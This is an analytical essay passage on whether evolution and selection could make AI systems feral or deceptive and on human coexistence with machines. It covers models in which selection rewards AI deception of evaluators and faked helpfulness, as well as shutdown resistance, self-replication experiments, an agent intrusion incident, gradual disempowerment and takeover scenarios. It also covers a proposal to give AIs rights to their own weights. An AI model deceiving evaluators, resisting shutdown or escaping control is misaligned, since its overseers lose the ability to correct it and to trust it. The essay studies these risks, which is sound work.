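Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In a strongly Darwinian population, small random changes occur often, copying is accurate but imperfect, and success depends on an individual's own traits. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, since they multiply at different rates but don't mutate. On most of these dimensions, AI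 development also falls towards the less Darwinian end:

| Dimension | Strongly Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Random mutation | Mostly deliberate design |
| Size of changes | Small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many systems, including rivals |
| Reason for success | The individual's own traits | Those traits, plus the owner's money and marketing |
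| Who decides what reproduces | Nobody | Companies and users |

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. Engineers can predict, imperfectly, what a change will do, and they keep the changes they want. Dog breeders did the same, and the outcome depended on what they wanted. They ruthlessly selected against dogs that attacked people, but they bred some dogs to attack other animals.

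Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication by who controls reproduction. Domesticated systems reproduce only as humans decide, while feral ones reproduce without human permission. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. By this standard, nearly all AI systems are domesticated, and their developers want them to be obedient and helpful. Fierce competition doesn't change that, because companies compete to please customers, who rarely want a machine that disobeys them.

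Boudry and Friederich do accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion. If superintelligent machines went feral and competed to survive, they would resist attempts to switch them off, and the danger would be grave.

The domestication argument is persuasive for traits that customers notice but weaker for traits they don't. The experimenters in the token market controlled all reproduction, yet accuracy still collapsed because the reproduction rule they set did not depend on it. A company that selects models by their sales may likewise select for something it never measures.

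Control over reproduction might also be too narrow a test. In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) use a computer model to argue that selection can act on things that never reproduce. They are interested in the chemistry from which life began. If the idea carries over to software, a system could become dominant by lasting longer than others and continuing to grow, without making unauthorised copies.

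### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels examined this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their term "evolvable AI" covers systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can evolve. Their main distinction, according to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, is between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. In breeder scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. These correspond closely to domesticated and feral evolution.

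Their evidence about ecosystems comes partly from programs that evolve inside a computer, such as those in Tierra, a digital world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared there, followed by parasites of parasites, though nobody had designed either. Such worlds show that blind selection can produce cheating, but they are sealed and their programs are simple, so they don't show how likely AI systems are to escape into an open environment.

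In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies at length to the trio's objections. He published a shorter version of the reply in PNAS.

The trio argue that domestication worked because breeders selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect whether a farmer can control a cow, whereas people select AI for cognitive ability, which does affect whether they can control it. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are a weak comparison because they can only choose chess moves. An agent that can send messages and run programs could use extra ability to get around its operator, if anything led it to do so.

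Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so users, hobbyists and criminals all influence which versions spread. The trio think this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry points out that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and that breeders with different aims select for different traits. Someone who breeds an AI for fraud may do great harm, but the purpose is still human, as it was when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive. He is right that the purpose is human, but this may matter little to the victims or to anyone trying to remove the system.

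**Are laboratories already close to an ecosystem?** The trio cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents use a language model to rewrite their own code. The system stores the agents in an archive, and successful ones produce further versions. Boudry notes that their success depends largely on two sets of programming tests that people chose, so he classes the system as breeding rather than natural selection.

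**Borrowing between lineages.** Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing makes AI evolution less Darwinian because it mixes the lines of descent. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares borrowing to the way bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might similarly work out what it needed to survive, then find the code and add it. Both descriptions can be correct, since borrowing can make the process both less Darwinian and more dangerous if it lets a useful trait spread faster than inheritance would.

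*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2 July 2026) argues that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a model does something disastrous once in a million uses, a hundred thousand tests would have about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, but a billion uses would produce it about a thousand times. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged by appearances and knew nothing of genetics. But a breeder's mistake affected one litter at a time, whereas a company may run the same faulty model in millions of places at once.

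The trio also write that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting. This overstates the results they cite, because Pan and colleagues designed their scenario to see whether self-copying would occur, and Palisade's Claude installed a different model rather than a copy of itself. The trio acknowledge in their reply that this self-replication is not yet a result of evolution.

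Finally, the trio appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that governments should not wait for scientific certainty when harm might be irreversible. Boudry objects that precaution has its own downsides. For example, some countries suspended a COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots, which the disease itself caused more often. He still grants that a precautionary principle against catastrophes may be reasonable, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

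### What evidence would decide between them

Both sides think blind selection among capable AI systems would be dangerous and want to prevent it. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they also think the AI debate focuses too much on human-level intelligence. A virus can be dangerous without any intelligence, and feral software could become dangerous long before it matched a person's. The two sides disagree about how near such evolution is and how strictly to prevent it. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, the trio want central human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", which would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models.

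Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone can measure it. They propose to check an AI system and its surroundings for five properties:

- it can create copies or new instances on its own
- changes to its memory, instructions, tools or code persist and pass on
- it has ways of producing variants, such as rewriting or merging itself
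- something selects among the variants, whether a test score, a market or evasion of removal
- it has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers

Their rules for release include signed versions that the developer can revoke, and bans on agents that acquire computing power or deploy themselves without supervision. Most of these are yes-or-no rules. A natural numerical threshold is a fitness of 1, since a feral population with lower fitness dies out.

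Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records showing which systems, instructions and memories came from which. Researchers could then apply the Price equation to real AI systems by measuring a trait that operators try to remove, such as resistance to shutdown, and comparing it with the number of descendants each system leaves. If resistant systems consistently left more descendants, operators would have lost control of selection, even if they still approved every copy. If resistant systems left fewer, domestication would be working. The decisive evidence for feral systems would be a population that survived repeated attempts to remove it and became harder to remove with each generation.

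In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The intrusion shows that agents can break out of the limits people set for them, but it is not evidence of natural selection, which requires inherited differences to spread over generations.

As evidence for domestication, Boudry cites newer models' better scores on alignment tests. Companies retrain models that deceive people, so deception should lower a model's fitness. But the scores would also rise if models became better at looking aligned during tests.

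### Harris's model

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, has built a formal model that addresses this difficulty. In his model, AI systems design their descendants. People don't control these designs, but they decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive, and that amount is the system's fitness. There are so many possible programs that a lineage practically never returns to an earlier one, so Harris represents all possible lineages as an endlessly branching tree.

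In biology, Ronald Fisher proved that average fitness cannot fall if there is no mutation. This follows from the Price equation when the trait *z* is fitness. Without mutation, the second term is zero, and the first is the variance of fitness divided by its average, which is never negative.

Mutation breaks this rule even for organisms. A very fit type may lose to a less fit one if small mutations ruin most of its offspring. Biologists call this effect the survival of the flattest, and Harris gives a formula for it. If organisms vary in two dimensions, a type with a fitness of 3 whose advantage disappears after a typical mutation grows by a factor of about 1.15 a generation. A type with a fitness of 1.5 that tolerates changes ten times as large grows by a factor of 1.36 and eventually takes over.

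Self-designing machines are much further from Fisher's conditions, because a successor may have almost nothing in common with its parent. Harris shows that fitness need not rise. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness falls for ever.

A program's long-term success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, a measure of average fitness over all the generations that descend from it. Suppose one program has a fitness of 2 but its descendants only replace themselves, while another has a fitness of 0.5 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. The second lineage is ahead by the fifth generation. A company that judged both programs by their immediate results would have stopped the second.

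Harris then proves that fitness does approach the highest value the lineages can reach if two assumptions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. The copied line keeps a good design from being lost in later redesigns. A small chance is enough. If the copied line has a fitness of 1.2 against 1.0 and begins with 1 per cent of the population, it reaches half in 25 generations, as in the earlier example. Starting from 0.01 per cent, it needs about 50.

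The result is less reassuring if AIs can deceive their evaluators. Suppose an AI's fitness is the sum of its real ability and the amount by which evaluators are deceived into overestimating it. Harris shows that selection then increases both. A system with a real ability of 1.0 that gains 0.2 through deception is as fit as an honest system with an ability of 1.2. The AI doesn't need to want anything for this to happen. People control fitness throughout the model, so domestication alone does not prevent deception from evolving.

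Boudry's point about retraining still matters because detection lowers a deceiver's fitness. If evaluators catch a fraction *p* of deceptive systems in each generation, and those systems leave no descendants, the rest have a fitness of 1.2 and the average fitness of all deceptive systems is 1.2 × (1 − *p*). Deception spreads when this average exceeds 1, which happens when evaluators catch fewer than one in six. The argument between Boudry and his critics therefore depends partly on a detection rate that nobody has measured. Better deceivers might also be harder to catch, so the rate could fall as they spread.

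Harris suggests basing machine reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than on human judgement. Machines would then gain nothing by flattering or misleading an evaluator. This works best where a program can check the answer, which is also the kind of work machines already master most easily. It is less useful for advice or management, where people have to judge the result.

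High fitness may also fail to protect people from rare disasters. Harris finds that catastrophes remain possible even at maximum fitness if there is no limit to the harm a system can do. He acknowledges that his model leaves out communication between AI systems and doesn't let these systems change how they design successors in response to people's behaviour. With both included, the model would probably show less human control.

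### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed change

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how fast a population adjusts after its environment changes. They test the expectation of Farmer and Belin that evolution would speed up greatly once artificial organisms controlled their own reproduction. Three mechanisms start from the same population:

| Mechanism | How behaviour improves | What limits the speed |
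|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Better-adapted lineages leave more offspring | How rare the best behaviour is at first |
| Lamarckian | Individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit the improvement | How well individuals learn |
| Agent-directed | Individuals also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best | Learning, the difficulty of the problem and the cost of search |

In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, and only one of them succeeds in a given generation. If the first succeeds 70 per cent of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 70 per cent of its members choose it. If everyone in a lineage chose the same action, the lineage would die out the first time that action failed. A lineage split equally between the two actions survives, but falls behind the best one by about 8 per cent a generation.

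Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Learning removes this dependence because individuals don't have to wait for a rare lineage to multiply. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed change is the fastest of the three and Darwinian change is the slowest. More variants always help, with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so 100 variants bring twice the gain of 10, and doubling the gain again takes 10,000. On hard problems, the gain approaches a ceiling.

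Faster adaptation can also take a population in the wrong direction. Suppose an evaluator wrongly rewards a lineage for choosing the first action 90 per cent of the time. A lineage that starts at 50 per cent will move towards 90, and its score will improve while its real loss grows from about 8 to about 14 per cent a generation. Lo and Zhao prove that more search only brings such a lineage to the wrong target sooner. Natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly.

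Evolution that is less Darwinian is not necessarily safer. Intelligent direction reduces the role of blind selection, as Boudry and Friederich argue, but it also makes the result depend more on the evaluator. A human breeder with a poor test could get a bad result faster than nature would.

### Systems without a drive to survive

Even if selection operates on AI systems, it might not give them a wish to dominate. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces values to the need of living things to maintain themselves. Organisms die if they stop repairing themselves and finding food, so natural selection has given them drives to avoid danger. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before its poison can kill it.

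Language models have no such history. Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that they produce answers for people and take their goals from users' requests. He concludes that they lack any motive to preserve themselves, compete for resources or dominate. *Instrumental succession*, another article from 2026, likewise warns against expecting engineered systems to behave like evolved ones. Boudry adds that a model gains nothing from deceiving someone, since its future copies don't depend on whether the deception works.

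That last claim holds for a single conversation but may not hold for a lineage of models. If a model's answers raise its test scores or sales, and its developer builds the next version from the most successful one, its answers affect how many descendants it has. Selection changed the behaviour of the agents in the arithmetic market even though they had no drives either.

The same danger could arise without selection. Many AI researchers argue that survival is useful for almost any goal, since a machine can't finish a task after someone switches it off. Heylighen rejects this argument because finding the best way to pursue a goal in the real world would require an impossible amount of computation. His objection rules out perfect planning, but an agent needs very little planning to see that a shutdown would interrupt its work.

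Heylighen's argument is more convincing as a description of where AI systems start. If some went feral, they would bring their training with them. A commenter on Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still behave like animals that people bred, and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. How long a feral AI stayed docile would depend on how much docility reduced its fitness. If 99 per cent of a feral population shut down when asked, and this lowered their fitness from 1.2 to 1.0, the obedient ones would fall to half the population in about 25 generations.

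## Whether humans and self-sufficient machines could coexist

Machines that could repair and reproduce themselves would not need people, but that alone would not rule out coexistence, since most species on Earth do not need people either. Coexistence becomes harder when two populations depend on the same scarce resource, a problem ecologists have studied for about a century.

### Competitive exclusion

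In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on a fixed supply of food. Each species thrived alone, but when he put them together, one died out. When he paired the species that had died out with a third species, both survived, because one fed mainly on bacteria in the open water and the other on yeast at the bottom of the tube.

Under the rule ecologists call competitive exclusion, two populations that need the same limiting resource cannot both persist indefinitely unless something separates their niches, or ways of living. Suppose a population grows at the rate *bR* − *d*, where *R* is the amount of the resource still available, *b* is how well the population uses it and *d* is its death rate. Its numbers hold steady only when *R* = *d*/*b*. If one population can hold steady with 2 units available and another needs 3, the first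 keeps growing until only 2 are left, and the second then shrinks to nothing. This happens even if the first never attacks the second and is only slightly more efficient.

The rule assumes stable conditions and enough time. Dozens of species of plankton live on the same few nutrients, probably because the seasons change before any one species can displace the others.

### Energy, land and materials

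People and machines both need energy, though in different forms. A hectare of wheat that yields 3.5 tonnes a year captures about 1.6 kilowatts as food, enough for 15 people. A hectare of solar panels supplies roughly 100 kilowatts on average, enough to run about 285 instances of the language model in the earlier example at 350 watts each. Leaving aside the costs of panels, chips and farming, machines would outbid people for the land if each instance could pay more than a nineteenth of what each person could.

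Machines don't need farmland, because solar panels work without soil or rain. Covering the Sahara with panels would supply about 90 terawatts, more than four times what humanity uses. As long as the machines' demand stayed below that level, they wouldn't have to compete with humans for farmland. But a machine economy that started at one terawatt and doubled its energy use every year would pass that level in less than seven years.

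Humans and machines need only some of the same materials. Both use steel and copper, but machines need little of the phosphorus that crops require. Even without competing with people, machines could harm them, since machines tolerate heat and pollution that would kill a person.

Ownership makes an economy different from Gause's tubes. A more efficient microbe takes the food, but a company that wants a farm has to buy it, and the farmer can refuse or charge a high price. Competitive exclusion is therefore a poor guide to what happens to landowners, and a better one to what happens to people who own nothing and have to buy food at prices that machines have driven up. It would apply to landowners too if the machines stopped respecting their titles. Butler's reason for thinking machines would go on respecting them was that machines would need people.

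### Butler's hope as a mathematical model

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test whether natural selection would make dependent machines treat people well. In their model, each AI instance earns resources, such as revenue, that can fund more instances. A self-directed instance uses all its resources this way, while an aligned instance gives up some of them to provide a service to people, such as public-health work. Alignment here means only this behaviour, so the machines don't have to care about people or plan ahead.

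The instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can stop them all at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike similarly crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many by hand. In the model, people likewise restore some instances after a shared failure, and they may favour those that have been helpful. Lo and Zhao call the accuracy of this choice targeting. When it is 0.9, an aligned instance has a 90 per cent chance of being restored and a self-directed one has a 10 per cent chance.

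Suppose 90 per cent of periods are normal and 10 per cent bring a shared failure. The table shows how much three lineages multiply in each kind of period. Growth compounds, so the lineage with the highest average logarithm of these numbers across periods grows the most in the long run.

| Lineage | Normal period | Shared failure | Average log growth | 100 instances after nine normal periods and one failure |
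|---|---|---|---|---|
| All self-directed | 1.3 | 0.05 | −0.063 | 53 |
| All aligned | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.075 | 212 |
| Half and half | 1.2 | 0.475 | 0.090 | 245 |

The self-directed lineage grows faster in nine periods out of ten but still shrinks overall, because each failure destroys 95 per cent of it. The mixed lineage does best. Its aligned half slightly reduces growth in normal periods, because helpful instances multiply more slowly, but offsets losses after a failure. Selection therefore favours some helpfulness.

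When people provide repairs but no other rewards, Lo and Zhao find that the share of aligned behaviour that maximises growth is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

where *p* is the chance of a shared failure, *c* is the fraction of growth that helping costs, *s* is targeting accuracy (above one half) and *h* is the machines' capacity to restore themselves divided by the human capacity to restore them. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The example corresponds to *p* = 0.1, *c* = 0.154, *s* = 0.947 and *h* = 0, which gives an aligned share of about 60 per cent.

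### How helpfulness disappears

Butler assumed that machines' dependence on people would be enough to keep them helpful, but in this model people also have to tell helpful machines from unhelpful ones. If people repair all machines alike, no helpfulness survives, however much the machines need them. A lineage that makes humanity richer or healthier bears the burden of doing so alone, while its rivals share the benefit. In the example, selection favours no alignment once people's accuracy in directing repairs to helpful machines falls below about 70 per cent.

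Self-repair has a similar effect. With targeting as accurate as in the example, helpfulness disappears once the machines' capacity to restore themselves reaches 59 per cent of the human capacity. The threshold is much lower in a case Lo and Zhao give, where failures occur in 2 per cent of periods and helping reduces growth by 10 per cent. Even perfect targeting then sustains an aligned share of at most 20 per cent, which falls to zero once self-repair reaches about a fifth of human capacity. More reliable machines would therefore gain less from being helpful, since they would need rescuing less often.

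Selection can push machines past these limits. A lineage may put resources into its own repair capacity instead of into helping people, and once this protects it better than helping does, the aligned share drops abruptly to zero. Growth in the number of machines can have the same effect without new technology. If technicians can restore only a fixed number of machines and the machine population grows tenfold, each machine can expect a tenth as much help, so its ability to restore itself matters more. A software patch is an exception, because one patch can repair any number of copies.

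People may also stop checking which machines deserve help. Checking takes effort, and people who skip it still benefit from machines that behave well because others check them. In the model, if everyone shares the benefits equally, natural selection among humans eliminates those who check. This is the least convincing part of the analysis, because human generations are long and societies have other ways to fund shared benefits, such as taxing everyone to pay for inspectors, as they do for food and aircraft.

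While people still control deployment, they can penalise machines they judge to be self-directed, but harsher penalties do not always produce more helpfulness. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces a machine's growth by 10 per cent, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15 per cent, escaping human control reduces it by 20 per cent, and evaluators make mistakes 10 per cent of the time. Genuinely helpful machines grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of an offender's growth. Openly self-directed machines grow fastest below that range, and machines that fake helpfulness grow fastest above it, because honest machines are sometimes penalised by mistake and successful fakers never are.

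### Dependence and human survival

Selection may favour some helpfulness in machines, but too little to keep people alive. The share of machine behaviour that must be aligned for people to survive depends on how much good each aligned act does and how much harm each self-directed act does. If the good and harm are equal, and machines' influence on human numbers grows without limit as they multiply, at least half of machine behaviour must be aligned.

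The 60 per cent in the example would be enough. If the machines gained some capacity for self-repair, a failure might multiply aligned instances by 1.1 instead of 0.9 and self-directed ones by 0.25 instead of 0.05. The aligned share that is best for the machines would then fall to about 39 per cent. They could also grow without any human repairs, and much faster than a human population. Under the model's assumptions, humanity would then die out, even though more than a third of machine behaviour would still help people.

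The outcome is different if machines cannot restore themselves. Fewer people then means fewer repairs, so the machine population shrinks as machines fail. The remaining machines do less harm, and people recover. Lo and Zhao prove that such machines cannot drive human numbers to zero. This partly supports Butler, but the protection is weak because it depends on the machine population collapsing, and in one simulation people suffer repeated declines. The model also treats population as a continuous quantity, so a few scattered survivors would count as persistence.

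When machines can repair themselves, the timing of failures can decide the outcome. If a larger human population can repair more machines, helpfulness becomes more valuable as the population grows and less valuable as it shrinks. In one simulation, five failures in the first human generation held the machines back long enough for people to multiply and for helpfulness to spread. Another run with the same starting conditions had only one early failure, and the human population fell towards zero. In 52 per cent of 1,000 such runs, people reached lasting growth within ten generations.

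These numbers illustrate a theory and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured how often whole lineages of AI would fail, how accurately people would target repairs, or how machine behaviour would affect human numbers, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that these quantities are hard to estimate. They also set the effect of machine behaviour on human numbers directly instead of deriving it from production or from competition for land and energy, so the model does not explicitly include competitive exclusion.

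Mixing also helps only if instances of a lineage choose independently. If they all acted alike in each period, the best strategy would be either full alignment or none. It would be full alignment in the original example and, by a narrow margin, none in the version with self-repair (average log growth of 0.0975 for self-directed behaviour against 0.0953 for aligned). Copies of one model often behave alike, so real outcomes might be more extreme than the 60 and 39 per cent figures.

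### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose their influence long before machines could run an economy alone. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for a loss of human control that involves no takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems could not work without people, and that this dependence weakens as machines become the better choice in one role after another.

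In the economy, people lose their wages and then their say in business decisions. In politics, a state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needs. Income tax and social contributions, most of which come from wages, supply about half of government revenue in rich countries. Machines could also come to produce most of what people read, watch and discuss. Ideas that are bad for people could then spread more easily, because a culture that ruined its workers would no longer ruin itself as well.

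Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. As in Hendrycks's argument, firms and countries that keep people in charge may also lose to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent these losses, because the designers would face the same pressures as everyone else.

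Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people have leverage when they strike, vote or rebel because the system needs them to do the work. Once machines can do it, employers lose nothing when people strike.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how such a process might end in extinction. In its story, robots gain legal rights, join the workforce and become most of the world's consumers and voters. Competitive exclusion then happens through the property market, as landowners earn more from solar panels and other infrastructure for machines than from crops. Food runs short, people protest without effect, and most starve, although nobody set out to kill them. Critch and Tsimerman present the story as a possibility to avoid, not a prediction, and it depends heavily on robots having the right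 to own things and vote.

### Owners, voters and resistance

If machines could not own property, it would be harder to argue that they would disempower people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes, makes Moravec's point that people would then still receive the income from capital. Machines could invest that income for them, and governments could tax any wages that machines earned. People with money would also decide which films and news services succeeded, whoever made them.

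In the notes, the critic makes a similar argument about the state. Presidents and heads of AI companies would keep their formal powers, and if their machines were truthful, they would learn of any danger to themselves in time to act. They would also be few enough to negotiate with one another. The critic therefore expects extreme concentration of power among humans, and guesses that the disempowerment of everyone is ten times less likely than either that or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Even if the critic is right, the billions of people who own almost nothing and command nobody would still face most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

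Owners might not keep their position either. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares them with the landowners of the Industrial Revolution, whom factory owners overtook despite starting with much less wealth, because factories brought higher returns than land. If people own 99 per cent of capital and it grows by 10 per cent a year, while machines own the other 1 per cent and it grows by 20 per cent, the machines will own half of all capital after about 53 years. People would by then be more than 150 times as rich, but they could still struggle to buy food if the price of land had risen even faster. They could keep up by investing in whatever the machines invest in, unless the best investments were closed to them.

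Giving machines voting rights would be a problem because they can copy themselves. *Human Indignity* (2018) argues that software with civil rights would soon make human votes inconsequential. If every running copy had a vote, anyone could win an election by buying enough chips. Letting only humans vote avoids this, but their votes matter only as long as officials, or the machines that work for them, carry out what voters decide.

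Norway offers some evidence that a state can serve citizens whose taxes it doesn't need. It became rich on oil and remained a democracy with generous public services. But it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Like every country so far, it has also always needed its people to work, including as nurses, teachers and soldiers.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people in these scenarios hardly react. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, he says, feedback always makes things worse, whereas past technologies have also provoked opposition that slowed or redirected them. He borrows a metaphor from the military historian Alex Roland, that technology may open a door but people decide whether to go through it. The local campaigns that have helped to stop American data centres are a small example. Jedlička also expects the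 anticipation of very capable AI to cause serious conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. His argument makes it seem less likely that humans would lose power smoothly, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and resisters would have less leverage with each job that machines took over.

### Trade and property rights for machines

Some legal scholars would protect people by giving machines more rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts humans and capable AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. Made-up payoffs show the structure, with the human result first in each pair:

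| | Machines keep the peace | Machines attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Salib and Goldstein propose to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Each side could then expect to gain from future trade. If trade adds 2 to both payoffs in the peaceful case, peace brings 5 and attacking a peaceful partner still brings 4, so neither side has a reason to strike first. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so the rights help only if each side believes that the other will keep the peace. The gain from trade also has to be large enough, because with a gain of only 0.5, peace would bring 3.5 and attacking a peaceful partner would again be the better choice.

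*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a purely selfish machine. If the machine steals what people make, they stop making it. If it could either seize goods worth 100 once or trade for a profit of 10 a year indefinitely, trade would be worth more as long as it discounted the future by less than 10 per cent a year. The paper argues that a machine that enslaved people would likewise feed and educate them if this raised their output, for the same reason that Butler's farmer treats his cattle well.

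These gains all depend on people having something to offer. In the paper's example, people protect themselves by withholding zinc, which would not work against machines that could mine their own. Human labour might then be worth less than the cost of a person's food, as in the earlier discussion of wages. Peace through trade therefore fails when machines can supply themselves, which is much the same condition under which Butler's hope fails.

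*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should have an inalienable right to its own weights and to the computing power it needs to exist. The paper treats the human ability to switch a machine off as the main reason the machine would try to take over, and the right is meant to remove that threat. This would be a large change from current law, which, according to *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), generally treats AI systems as tools or products that cannot own anything. That paper adds that legal personhood for corporations was meant to pool human resources rather than to create independent economic agents. *Against Coercion* leaves open how to count owners who can copy themselves.

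Giving machines property rights would weaken other protections for people. The argument that people will stay rich assumes that machines own nothing, and the machines in Lo and Zhao's model treat people well only while they need people for repairs. A machine that owned its computing power could pay for its own repairs. Governments could try to limit the damage by letting machines make contracts but not vote, taxing their income, or restricting how many copies of a machine may own property, but they would need a way to enforce these limits.

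The law already protects people who could not defend themselves. Pensioners keep their savings although younger people could easily take them, partly because younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Machines would not share those motives unless people built them in. The United States signed several hundred treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them as it came to need those nations' trade and military help less. Humans decided whether to keep the rules in both cases, but if machines do the work of police and soldiers, the safety of human property will depend on the orders those machines follow.

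## Enhancement, brain emulation and merging with machines

In most of these scenarios, machines keep improving while people stay as they are. Transhumanists answer that people can change too. Bernal proposed surgery in 1929, and his successors propose selecting genes, connecting brains to computers or copying brains into them. Each method would have to be feasible and also fast enough to keep up with machines. A company that releases a new AI model every four months, as in the earlier example, releases 75 models in a human generation of 25 years.

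### Genetic selection

In fertility treatment, doctors usually create several embryos and transfer one. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. Parents who want a cleverer child would pick the embryo with the highest score for intelligence. The expected gain over an average embryo is roughly

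gain = *e* × 15 × √(*r*²/2)

IQ points, where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and *r*² is the share of the differences between people that the score predicts. The formula divides by two because siblings vary less than strangers. The factor *e* rises slowly with the number of embryos, from 1.5 for ten to 2.5 for a hundred.

Published estimates differ mainly in how accurate they assume the score to be. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, calculated a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, which corresponds to an *r*² of one half. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), by Ehud Karavani and colleagues, used the much weaker scores that existed at the time and found an average gain of about 2.5 points. Spread over a human generation, even the higher figure is less than half a point a year.

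The physicist Stephen Hsu expects much more. In the Nautilus article *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, he estimates very roughly that improving every relevant gene at once would raise intelligence by 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of over 1,000. Selection at 11.5 points a round would take more than 3,000 years to add that much, so Hsu relies on editing embryos directly. Nobody can safely make thousands of edits to one embryo. His estimate also assumes that small genetic effects keep adding up far beyond the observed range. IQ has no clear meaning at that level, because the tests rank people against one another.

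Hsu expects better minds to improve the software that analyses genomes, which would in turn produce better minds. But each round must wait for children to grow up. Laboratories might avoid some of the delay by growing eggs and sperm from embryonic cells and selecting embryos over several generations in a dish. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ten generations of selection would add no more than 130 IQ points. The final embryo would still need about twenty years to grow up, during which the AI company would release 60 models. Hsu thinks enhanced humans will drive change for a century and then perhaps be overtaken.

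### Brain-computer interfaces

An implant can help an adult immediately. Electrodes in or on the brain record the activity of neurons, and software works out which movement or word the person intends. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), Nicholas Card and colleagues describe a man with motor neurone disease whose 256 electrodes let him communicate at about 32 words a minute, with 97 per cent of the words correct. A participant in an earlier study had reached 62 words a minute, but with about a quarter of the words wrong. People in ordinary conversation speak at around 160 words a minute.

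Few people have such implants. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, said 12 people had received its device by September 2025 and that its trials had 21 participants by January 2026. The users are severely paralysed, and the implants restore some of their lost abilities. None of these results shows a healthy person gaining an ability that other people lack.

English text carries about one bit of information per letter, so writing at 32 words a minute conveys about 3 bits a second, and conversation conveys about 13. Neuralink's first user controlled a cursor at around 8 bits a second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people do almost everything, from typing to playing video games, at about 10 bits a second. If they are right, better electrodes would help paralysed people reach that rate but wouldn't take anyone far past it,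 because the limit lies in the brain. A language model that writes 50 tokens a second produces nearly 200 bits a second, and two data centres can exchange billions of bits a second.

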